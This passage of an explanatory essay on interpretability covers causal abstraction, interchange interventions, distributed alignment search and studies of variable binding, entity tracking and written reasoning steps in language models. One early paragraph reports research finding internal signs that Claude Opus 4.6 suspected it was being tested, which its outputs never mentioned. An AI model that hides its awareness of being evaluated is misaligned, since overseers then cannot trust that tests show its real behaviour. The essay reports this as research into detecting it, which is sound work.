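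A concept label doesn't show whether a component works like a belief or a goal. Suppose a greenhouse controller has two variables that both hold 20, one for the measured temperature and one for the target. Both have the content "the greenhouse is at 20 degrees", but the first works like a belief and the second like a goal. Only the rest of the program distinguishes them. Chalmers finds that existing methods each provide part of what is needed to log a model's beliefs and goals. Autoencoder features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions, probes test only for propositions that someone has chosen, and a model's written reasoning contains whole propositions but may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

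Chalmers answers the objection that language models have no beliefs or desires to record by saying that the project needs only states that play a broadly similar role. These states need not be conscious or closely resemble human ones. The arguments of Ramsey and colleagues raise a different problem, since a network might behave as if it believed something without having a separate state for that belief. This would rule out a log with one component per belief, but Chalmers also allows interpretation to draw on behaviour. The log would have to be selective too, because someone who believes that there are three readings presumably also believes that there aren't four, or five, and so on without end.

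The translations from Anthropic's method already read like entries in such a log, so they are a good test of how hard an entry is to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned any suspicion. The signs became rarer or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and steering changed them in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they doubt that this shows it is a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same ways. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need cases where they predict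 different results, such as a stilted, exam-like prompt that the model has good reason to think came from a real user.

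## How can one test whether a network computes with a given variable?

Suppose someone believes that a network averages three readings in two steps:

```
partial := r1 + r2
average := (partial + r3) / 3
```

The first averaging network, whose single hidden unit adds all three readings, gives the same average as this program on every input. Comparing their outputs therefore can't show whether the network has anything like the variable `partial`. A better test is to change the variable in the program, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree.

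An interchange intervention takes the new value from a second input. Let the base input be 12, 15 and 18, and the source input 20, 20 and 20. On the source, partial is 40. If the program runs on the base but uses this 40 instead of 27, it outputs (40 + 18) / 3, or about 19.3. The only candidate for partial in the network is the hidden unit, which holds 45 on the base and 60 on the source. Replacing the 45 with 60 makes the network output 20. The outputs differ, so the unit does not hold partial. If we instead hypothesize that the unit holds the total of all three readings, replacing the base total with the source total makes both the program and the network output 20, and they agree for every other pair of inputs too.

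### Programs as causal models

Causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, describes both the program and the network as causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that calculates its value from those of other variables. A neural network is a causal model in which each unit is a variable and the formula for its activation is its mechanism. An intervention changes a mechanism, for example by replacing it with a constant.

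A program with a loop needs rewriting first, with a new variable for each stage, because its variables change as it runs, whereas a variable in this kind of causal model usually has only one value per run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) does this for bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Each position in the list gets a separate variable for every pass. In the temperature program, total would become total₀, total₁, total₂ and so on, one for each time the program reaches the "while" line. The programmer's claim that one storage place holds all of these values is then separate, and testing any single variable does not check it.

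### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the theory with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It receives two pairs of binary digits and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. The answer for (1, 0, 1, 0) is "yes", because the digits differ in both pairs. The answer for (1, 1, 1, 0) is "no". Psychologists use a version of this task with shapes and faces to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The obvious program has two intermediate variables:

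```
B1 := (A1 = A2)
B2 := (A3 = A4)
C  := (B1 = B2)
```

The network has two layers of four hidden units and one output unit. Writing relu(n) for a function that returns n if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the activations are:

- **First layer:** h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = relu(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = relu(x₄ − x₃)
- **Second layer:** g₁ = relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = relu(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = relu(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = relu(h₃ + h₄)
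- **Output:** y = relu(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no". The units h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the first two digits are the same, and one of them is 1 if the digits differ. So the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B1, and h₃ and h₄ to B2.

To test the first half of this, let (1, 0, 1, 0) be the base input and replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from various sources:

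| Source | Answer on the source | First layer after the swap | Output after the swap | Program with B1 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, "yes" | "yes" |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | "no" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01, "no" | "no" |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | "yes" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01, "no" | "no" |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | "no" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, "yes" | "yes" |

The source (1, 1, 0, 0) is an especially good test because the correct answer is "yes" for both the base and the source, but combining the first pair of one with the second pair of the other should give "no". The swap does give "no", whereas a swap that only carried over the source's final answer would have given "yes".

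A proposed match can also fail the test. If someone matched B1 with h₁ and h₃ instead, the source (1, 1, 0, 0) would change the first layer to (0, 0, 0, 0). The network would then output 0, which means "yes", but the program would still output "no".

There are 16 possible inputs, so each variable can be tested on 256 pairs of base and source inputs. With the original matching, the output depends only on whether h₁ equals h₂ and whether h₃ equals h₄, so the program and the network agree on all 256 pairs.

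### The definition

The share of swaps on which they agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. Let X be a variable of the program H, and let P be the part of the network N that someone has matched with it. For a base input b and a source input s, let H(b, X from s) be the program's output on b when X has the value it would have on s, and let N(b, P from s) be the network's output after the matching swap. Then:

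accuracy = (number of pairs b, s for which N(b, P from s) = H(b, X from s)) / (number of pairs tested)

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the result is just the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the program's outputs.

An accuracy of 100 per cent on every possible swap is evidence of an exact relation between the two models. Let τ be the map that reads a state of the network as a state of the program, and let ω be the map that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The program is an exact abstraction of the network if

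τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. In words, changing the network, running it and then reading off the program's variables must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the program and running that.

This requirement has the same form as Hoare's for abstraction functions, but with interventions in place of operations such as adding a temperature to a set. It is stricter than Cummins's requirement for an adding machine, which compares only button presses and displays, because the two systems must also match in what would happen if their internal values were different.

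Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can break any such matching down into three simplifications. In the network that compares pairs, the first is to ignore the second hidden layer, which corresponds to no variable in the program. The second is to merge h₁ and h₂ into a single variable. The third is to merge some of its values, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "different". A researcher can find these meanings by running the program and the network on the same input and labeling the network's activations with B1's value in the program. If the same activations get different labels on different inputs, the hypothesis is wrong.

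### Searching for a rotation

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of the difficulty. A network receives two digits, x₁ and x₂, and has to output a positive number only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold

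h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. This works for all four inputs. But suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first digit. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the program "x₁ and x₂" changes from false to true. Replacing h₁ with its source value of 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means false.

The network does have the two digits, but its weights rotate them by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If the swap changes the first of these coordinates and then rotates them by 20 degrees again, the hidden activations become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is now 0.08, which means true. The first test failed only because it assumed that each variable had its own unit.

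In this example, the right rotation is obvious from the weights. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable of the program should have.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, reverse the rotation and let the network finish.
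4. Compare the output with the program's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, without ever changing the network's weights.

The program therefore guides the search, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without a hypothesis about what the network computes. Choosing the number of dimensions in advance can mean repeating the search for many sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns the size as well. It gives each variable an adjustable boundary in the list of rotated coordinates and, during the search, copies coordinates near the boundary only in part.

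### What trained networks do

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects, using random vectors as the objects instead of binary digits. Its answers were all correct on new vectors. Marcus doubted that such networks could learn this kind of general rule, but the result depends on representing each object as a pattern over several units.

Three programs that always give the same answers were possible descriptions of how it did this. One works out whether each pair matches, as in the program with B1 and B2. Another does this only for the first pair and leaves everything else to the last step. The third merely stores the first object until the last step. Since their outputs are identical, only interventions can distinguish them. These are the best accuracies for the first hidden layer, where guessing would give about 0.50:

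| Intermediate variables | Best learned rotation | Best grouping of neurons in a search |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Using the grouping of neurons closest to the learned rotation raised the score for the first program only to 0.73. A rotation matched the program perfectly, but no grouping of neurons did. In the third layer, even the best rotation scored about 0.5, so the variables were no longer there to swap. These scores may be slightly too high, because each is the best of three searches and was measured on the pairs that the searches used.

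A subspace can pass the test without holding the variable in question. For example, it might hold the identities of the two objects, which later layers then compare to work out whether they match. The researchers checked for this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair, to try to swap the first object's identity on its own. This scored only 0.51, so the subspace seems to store whether the objects match without storing the objects themselves.

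The same check gave a different result for the language model BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Someone talking in a taxi is talking in a car, but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The hypothesised program has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether there is a negation. Distributed alignment search found a perfect match in BERT's ninth layer. However, a second rotation could separate the two words within the entailment subspace with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the supposed entailment variable was closer to a record with one field for each word.

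A programmer would care whether a variable holds two words or only "true" or "false" for whether one entails the other, because the two words can be used for many other purposes. An ordinary interchange intervention does not reveal which of these the variable holds, since swapping both words also swaps whether one entails the other.

### A definition of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard turn this procedure into a definition. A system implements a program if the program is an abstraction of the system under some permitted re-description, such as a rotation. The re-description must be one-to-one so that it neither loses nor adds information. Researchers can then group the new coordinates into variables, just as they grouped h₁ and h₂.

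The definition depends on which re-descriptions are permitted, as an example from the three philosophers shows. A circuit calculates whether the first pair matches, but it calculates the final answer directly from all four digits, without calculating whether the second pair matches. Anyone who knows whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is can still deduce whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. A one-to-one re-description can therefore replace the final answer with B2, and the circuit then has exactly the form of the program with B1 and B2.

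Many people would deny that this circuit uses B2, because setting B2 by hand would mean rewriting part of the circuit, not just changing a number it already holds. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept it as an implementation in a minimal sense, because an engineer can learn from the re-description exactly how to control the circuit. They add that a true claim about implementation may not explain much. A rule permitting only rotations would exclude this circuit, but also the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found. Without any restriction, the definition becomes very easy to satisfy.

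On this view, a part of a network gets its content from the variable it implements, provided the inputs and outputs already stand for something. If the last two inputs represent facial expressions, the units matched with B2 represent whether the expressions are the same. These units can also meet Harding's condition that misrepresentation must be possible, since swapping in the wrong value makes the network give the wrong answer.

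### Networks built from known programs

When a test on a trained network gives a poor score, the network may not use the variable, or the method may have tested the wrong part of the network. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the method on networks whose program they already know.

One way to get such a network is to compile a program into one. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, translates programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to what attention and feed-forward layers can do. One example program calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first sets a variable to 1 if the current token is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages this variable over the tokens so far. The compiler gives every variable its own place in each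 token's vector, so researchers know where the variable is before they test a method, and the method is wrong if it can't find the variable there.

Compiled networks are easier to interpret than trained ones because their variables don't overlap and most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks. InterpBench, a collection of networks that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, was meant to be more realistic. Its transformers are trained by gradient descent, partly to behave like a chosen program when values are swapped. The program is therefore known, but the weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

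Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". They used it to grade methods that look for the connections a task depends on, which is a different problem from locating a variable. A method scores 1 if it ranks every connection that the known program uses above all the others, and about 0.5 if its ranking is no better than chance. The best method scored 0.81. Surprisingly, a method that tests each connection directly by swapping its value scored only 0.28. This swapping method did best on GPT-2, where researchers don't know the true connections and can only check how well the selected ones reproduce the model's behaviour. It did worse than most of the others on Qwen 2.5, judged in the same way.

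Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have performed worse because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. It also changes one connection at a time, and changing several together can have quite a different effect.

### A benchmark for language models

The other half of the benchmark is about variables. For each task, Mueller and colleagues wrote down a program that a language model might be using, along with fixed pairs of base and source inputs. They kept only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap would count against the hypothesis and not just show that the model can't do the task.

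One program adds two-digit numbers and stores the carry from the ones column in a variable. For the base input, 17 + 25, the carry is 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and the answer is 42. For the source input, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the program adds 17 and 25 with the carry from the source, it gets 32. A model that uses such a variable should therefore also answer 32 to 17 + 25 when someone replaces the activations that represent the carry with those from the source.

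Another program answers multiple-choice questions by finding the position of the correct choice and then looking up its letter. To separate these two variables, one can use a source with different letters as well as a different correct position. Suppose the choices in the base are labelled A, B, C and D and the fourth is correct, while those in the source are labelled W, X, Y and Z and the second is correct. Swapping in the source's position should give B, the second letter in the base, and swapping in the source's letter should give X.

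The following scores are percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Variable | Model | Distributed alignment search | Swapping the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the correct choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the correct choice | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
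| Carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 35 (45) |
| Carry | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |

The position of the correct choice scores well. A perfect score for the letter is weaker evidence, because replacing the whole vector also achieves a perfect score in some layers. A vector near the end of the model may contain little besides the answer, in which case copying the vector copies the answer.

The swaps work much less well for the carry. Llama gets 96 per cent of the additions right, but even in the best layer, more than a third of the swaps don't have the expected effect. Llama may add numbers in some other way, or it may store the carry somewhere the researchers didn't look, as they tried only a few token positions in each layer.

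Mueller and colleagues also chose sparse autoencoder features using the program and tried swapping them. On Llama, this scored 58 per cent for the position of the correct choice, compared with 66 per cent for a selection of neurons. Across the benchmark, the features were no better than neurons. This adds to the evidence that autoencoders may not divide activations the way the network uses them.

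The benchmark then became the basis of a competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the part about variables. The team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. For prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of", this raised Llama's average score from 75 to 84 per cent for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. It did not improve the score for the carry. The organisers warn that a sufficiently flexible function may learn a variable that the model itself doesn't have, and ask for further checks before anyone treats the higher scores as progress.

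### Hypotheses that fit some inputs

An accuracy of 65 per cent could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. To tell these cases apart, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, test many pairs of inputs and record the pairs for which the network agrees with the program when values are swapped in either direction. They then look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs show this agreement.

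The researchers first trained GPT-2 to judge statements of the form "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R each say whether two tokens are the same or different. The model reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. It could instead have learned "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same answer. The researchers began with a hypothesis with only one variable, the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a place in the seventh layer that matched this variable on about 78 per cent of swaps.

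The inputs fell into two groups, one in which "P and Q" is false and one in which it is true. This suggests that the model stores only R in the tested place, rather than the answer. When "P and Q" is false, the answer is the same as R, so swapping R has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "P and Q" is true, the answer is always true, so swaps within that group can't show any difference. The mistake appears only in swaps between groups. Suppose P and Q are both true on the base input, while P and R are false on the source input. Swapping the answer should give "false", but if the swap only makes R false, the model still answers "true" because P and Q remain true.

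Li and colleagues therefore added a variable for "P and Q", found it elsewhere in the model and repeated the procedure. An earlier place that partly matched this variable separated inputs by P. After two rounds they had the program "(P and Q) or R", and could rule out the alternative, which never calculates "P and Q". Unlike researchers in most cases, they already knew that P, Q and R were the relevant properties, and only had to notice which of them divided the groups.

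One can also use the method to diagnose larger models. In one test, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 per cent of pairs agreed, but those pairs mostly involved the first three statements and the last one. The model seems to use position at the ends of the list and something else in the middle.

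In another test, the researchers looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that holds the language of a city. Overall accuracy was only 14.3 per cent, though it reached about 98 per cent for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are weak evidence, because swapping the language between two cities that share it should not change the answer, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also pass.

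Another response to an imperfect score is to change the program until it fits. The hidden unit that adds up three readings can't go above 60. If the base readings are 12, 15 and 18 and the source readings are 25, 30 and 35, swapping in the source total of 90 should give an average of 30, but the network outputs 20 because the unit stops at 60. If the program's variable is instead "the smaller of the total and 60", every swap agrees. Interchange intervention accuracy will always favour this second description, under which the unit makes no errors.

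Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the same problem and doubt that the better-fitting program is always the better explanation. A simpler program may predict more about new inputs. If the larger system tends to correct certain outputs as errors, it also makes sense to describe the network by the program it is being corrected towards. A swap can't show whether an output is an error, because that depends on something outside the network as it is now.

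### Looking for variables without a hypothesis

For all of these tests, someone must first propose a program. That is possible for a network that adds numbers, because people understand addition, but much harder for one that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the variables using only measurements of the network.

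Saulus and colleagues assume that many units affect many others through a small number of hidden factors. For example, if each of three units influences each of four later units, there are 12 separate influences. If all of them pass through one factor, such as a sum, they can be described by three links into the factor and four out of it. The method searches for the set of factors that accounts for all the influences with few links. They prove that, when a system has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it.

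Several sets of factors might describe the same influences equally well. To rule this out, the researchers assume that every factor has some units that influence it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences. They call these units anchors, and the method doesn't require knowing in advance which units they are. Under this and some further assumptions, the method can recover the true factors, apart from simple changes in how their values are expressed. For example, it presumably could not distinguish a factor that holds a sum from one that holds twice the sum.

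So far, the theory has been tested on simulated systems with known factors, and the method has been applied to one network that does arithmetic. In a language model, most units help represent many things at once (superposition), which could make the assumption about anchors hard to meet. The method also doesn't name the factors it finds, so a person would still have to work out what each one stands for.

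## What variables have been found in language models?

In the temperature program, `total` keeps one role for the whole run, can hold any number and gets a new value on every pass. The next addition and the final division both use it. The variables researchers have found in language models have some of these properties, but usually not all.

### A transformer that learned to look up variables

The closest match so far is in a small transformer that Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained for the purpose. It received programs of 16 assignments followed by a query. This is a shortened example:

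```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The correct output for the last line is the value of z, which is 8 because z equals q, q equals b and b equals 8. The lines for k and m are distractors. In training, the chain from the query to its number had one to four links. The transformer had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, and it was trained on 450,000 programs like this one and no other text or code.

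Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Outputs digits more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Favours the number on the first line or, failing that, the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked fairly well because the researchers favoured long chains when generating the programs, and the number at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program. Training runs from six random seeds went through the same three phases.

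To trace how the finished network finds an answer, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions, one place at a time. The source program differed only in the number at the root of the chain, for example 5 instead of 8. If a swap made the network output 5, the value must have been passing through that place. For the program above, the route is roughly this:

1. Up to about layer 6, the value is at the token "8" in b = 8.
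2. In layers 6 and 7, attention copies it to the "b" in q = b.
3. In the next two layers or so, attention copies it to the "q" in z = q.
4. By layer 10, it has reached the "z" in the query.
5. In layer 11, attention copies it to the colon, where the network outputs 8.

Attention here works like a memory address. For the model to find the right number for q = b, the line b = 8 has to carry both the value 8 and the name b. The researchers found a separate subspace for each, with 10 dimensions for the number and 26 for the name. Swapping only the number's subspace had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name's subspace did so 87 per cent of the time. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) also compares attention to a memory address, for transformers in general.

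These subspaces keep their roles from line to line and program to program. One attention head handled two different links of the chain, which suggests that values have a similar format on different lines. The network also did equally well when its training left out 10 per cent of the pairings of letters and numbers. This partly answers Marcus's claim that the popular networks of his day lacked variables, although he asked for rules that extend to symbols a network has never had to produce.

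The likeness to a program's memory is weaker in other ways. In the paper's examples, each letter gets a value only once, so the experiments provide little evidence about overwriting. The network also only copies numbers and never has to add to a stored number, as a program does with a gatherer.

The network also doesn't seem to hold the state of the whole program in any single place. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered at most 31 per cent of the assigned values, and got the complete state right 9 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only what the query requires. But tokens in this kind of transformer can't attend to later ones, so nothing computed on the assignment lines can depend on a query that comes after them. It seems more likely that each line holds the value of its own variable and that the network never collects these values in one place.

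The finished network still uses the old shortcut. If the answer is on the first line of a program with a longer chain, the number mostly goes straight to the colon in the first layer, without passing along the chain. This works only for programs of about the usual length. With fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, accuracy stayed high when the answer was on a later line but fell sharply when it was on the first, so the network was finding those first-line values by their position rather than their name.

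Even the main mechanism isn't fully clear. The network handled chains of up to 13 links if the answer was not on the first two lines. A value that moved one link per layer would need more layers than the network has, so the route above can't explain this result. In programs with four links, the researchers could trace the value only as far as the second link. The network may sometimes skip links, or the longest chains may be easier than they look, because a chain that takes up 13 of 16 lines leaves few other numbers to choose from.

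### Binding in pretrained models

Ordinary language models face a similar problem whenever a text links several things in pairs. To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model has to connect Ann with pie and keep that pair separate from Pete and jam, a task researchers call binding.

Wu and colleagues summarise earlier work on how language models track which attribute belongs to which name. Feng and Steinhardt found that models link a name to its attribute by adding matching vectors, which they called binding IDs, to the representations of both. They found these IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and could transfer them from one task to another. Dai and colleagues later found that a small subspace encodes the order of the pairs, and that editing it changes which attribute the model assigns to each name.

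Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B uses this order. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains. The researchers proposed that the model first finds that the right drink came second, then uses this position to fetch the word "coffee". They call the stored position a pointer, like a program variable that holds an address.

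They tested this with another story, in which Carla comes first and drinks tea. They copied the activations at the final token from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activations held the drink itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer to the first drink explains this, because beer comes first in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 cases.

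This pointer keeps one role whatever the names and drinks are, but in these stories it has only two possible values. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that position was not enough. Their experiments distinguish three ways to find an answer. Take these two inputs:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
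- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the final token's activations from the source into the original, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. The new answer depends on what those activations hold:

| What the activations hold | New answer |
|---|---|
| A position, "second group" | jam |
| The name in the question, "Ann" | ale |
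| A pointer to the answer word, "pie" | pie |

The last possibility seems odd, since a pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from "pie" itself. The researchers therefore changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a food the original never mentions. Copying at the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, so the activations there held a pointer whose target was missing from the original. Copying one layer later made the model answer "cod".

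Nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, used a mixture of all three mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. Li and colleagues saw the same contrast between the ends and the middle when they tested a position variable in that model. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 scored by treating every group as equally likely.

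Later experiments on binding, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), separated order and name into different subspaces of the vectors that control attention. So there may be several variables, each with a clear role. But the position variable is less exact than an index in a program, because a model looking up the tenth item of a list may get the ninth or eleventh.

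### What happens when the state changes

A program that swaps the values of two variables overwrites both. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. In its prompts, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the final question is what R contains.

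In four Gemma and Llama models, the researchers found that the original pairs stay unchanged after the swap. When the question is about R, the model redirects the lookup from the first pair to the second and retrieves "sock" from the sentence that originally mentioned it. A model that overwrote its bindings would link R with the sock as soon as it processed the swap. Replacing activations just after the swap mainly affected the answer for one box, while replacing them at the end of the question affected the answer for every box, and more strongly.

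In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. Changing the ID that the key heads were matching moved their strongest attention to the other pair in 47 per cent of cases. In the other three models, the same change had this effect in at most 6 per cent of cases, so the IDs may work differently there.

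Results are similar for longer sequences of changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used instructions to put objects in, remove them from or move them between seven boxes. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token before its answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90 per cent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 50 per cent. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time, where chance is about 12 per cent. The activations at that token encoded the contents of the box in question, but not a full record of all seven boxes. Further probes found no sign that the model processed the changes in order, either along the text or from layer to layer.

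When the text says to remove an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed, but the mark doesn't depend on the box. Tang and colleagues predicted when this bug would cause errors. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B omitted it from Box 3's contents in 84 per cent of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. The original test set didn't reveal the problem because each kind of object appeared in only one box.

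Erasing the mark brought the hat back in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures, but it helped in only 24 per cent when an object was removed and later put in another box. The correct answer in that case depends on the order of the instructions. A program handles this order automatically because each assignment to a variable replaces its previous value.

### Models that work with code

In real code, a variable's value is often unknown until the program runs, but its role is visible in the text. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for Sajaniemi's eleven roles in five language models. They wrote rules that labelled the roles in 126,926 files of code, then used linear probes to distinguish variables that had a role, such as gatherer, from similar variables that didn't. The probes scored a variable with the role higher than one without it about 91 per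 cent of the time. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this by less than two percentage points.

The probes were less reliable when the researchers edited a program so that a variable lost its role. They scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, but still assigned the old role to about 70 per cent of the edited variables. The probes were evidently responding partly to other things that tend to accompany the role.

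Vasson and colleagues also tried to change the roles in code as the models wrote it. Removing a role's direction from Gemma 3 12B eliminated the role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Across the models, these directions did not clearly produce successful changes more often than random directions did. The models therefore contain information about roles, but changing these directions doesn't reliably change a role while leaving the rest of the program intact.

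Information about a value can also be present before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs with single-digit answers. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the answer from the activations. They also copied those activations into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from them.

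On average, the probe succeeded 10.7 layers before the model did, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. Whether the same calculation was written as a loop or as separate lines, the answer became readable at about the same point, but the two versions differed in whether and when it became usable. In a program, by contrast, the next line can use a value once it has been stored. The model's gap may be smaller in normal operation, though, because the later layers usually have the code available too.

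A model can avoid some of these difficulties by writing values down. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, which learned from records of running Python programs. It predicts how a program runs line by line and includes the variables' values in the text it generates.

### Written reasoning steps

Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) argue that these steps work like variables in a program. They trained the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers digit by digit and to find the path with the highest sum through a grid. The model began to struggle at three-digit multiplication without written steps, but was nearly perfect with them. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in the steps made little difference, so the steps seem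 to matter mainly as a place to store results.

The researchers then changed single numbers in the steps and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the model first multiplies 3 × 7 = 21, so it writes 1 and carries 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4. The next step should then be 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, which changes the result from 59451 to 59471, and the model did write 59471.

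These written numbers are the easiest candidates to recognise as variables. Anyone can read them, later steps use them, and if someone changes a value, the model continues from the changed one. The model writes each new value further along in the text instead of overwriting the old one, much like the rewritten temperature program with total₀, total₁ and total₂.

Even so, the model did not always use what it had written. Changing a written value had the expected effect less often in multiplication than in the grid task, and the most common reason was that the model took a shortcut. When the model multiplied 7967 by the digit 1, the researchers changed a written carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still wrote 7967 as the result for that row, apparently by copying the number. The model had learned a fixed format for its steps, so the experiment doesn't show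 how often larger models' written reasoning works this way.

### A sum shared by months, weekdays and hours

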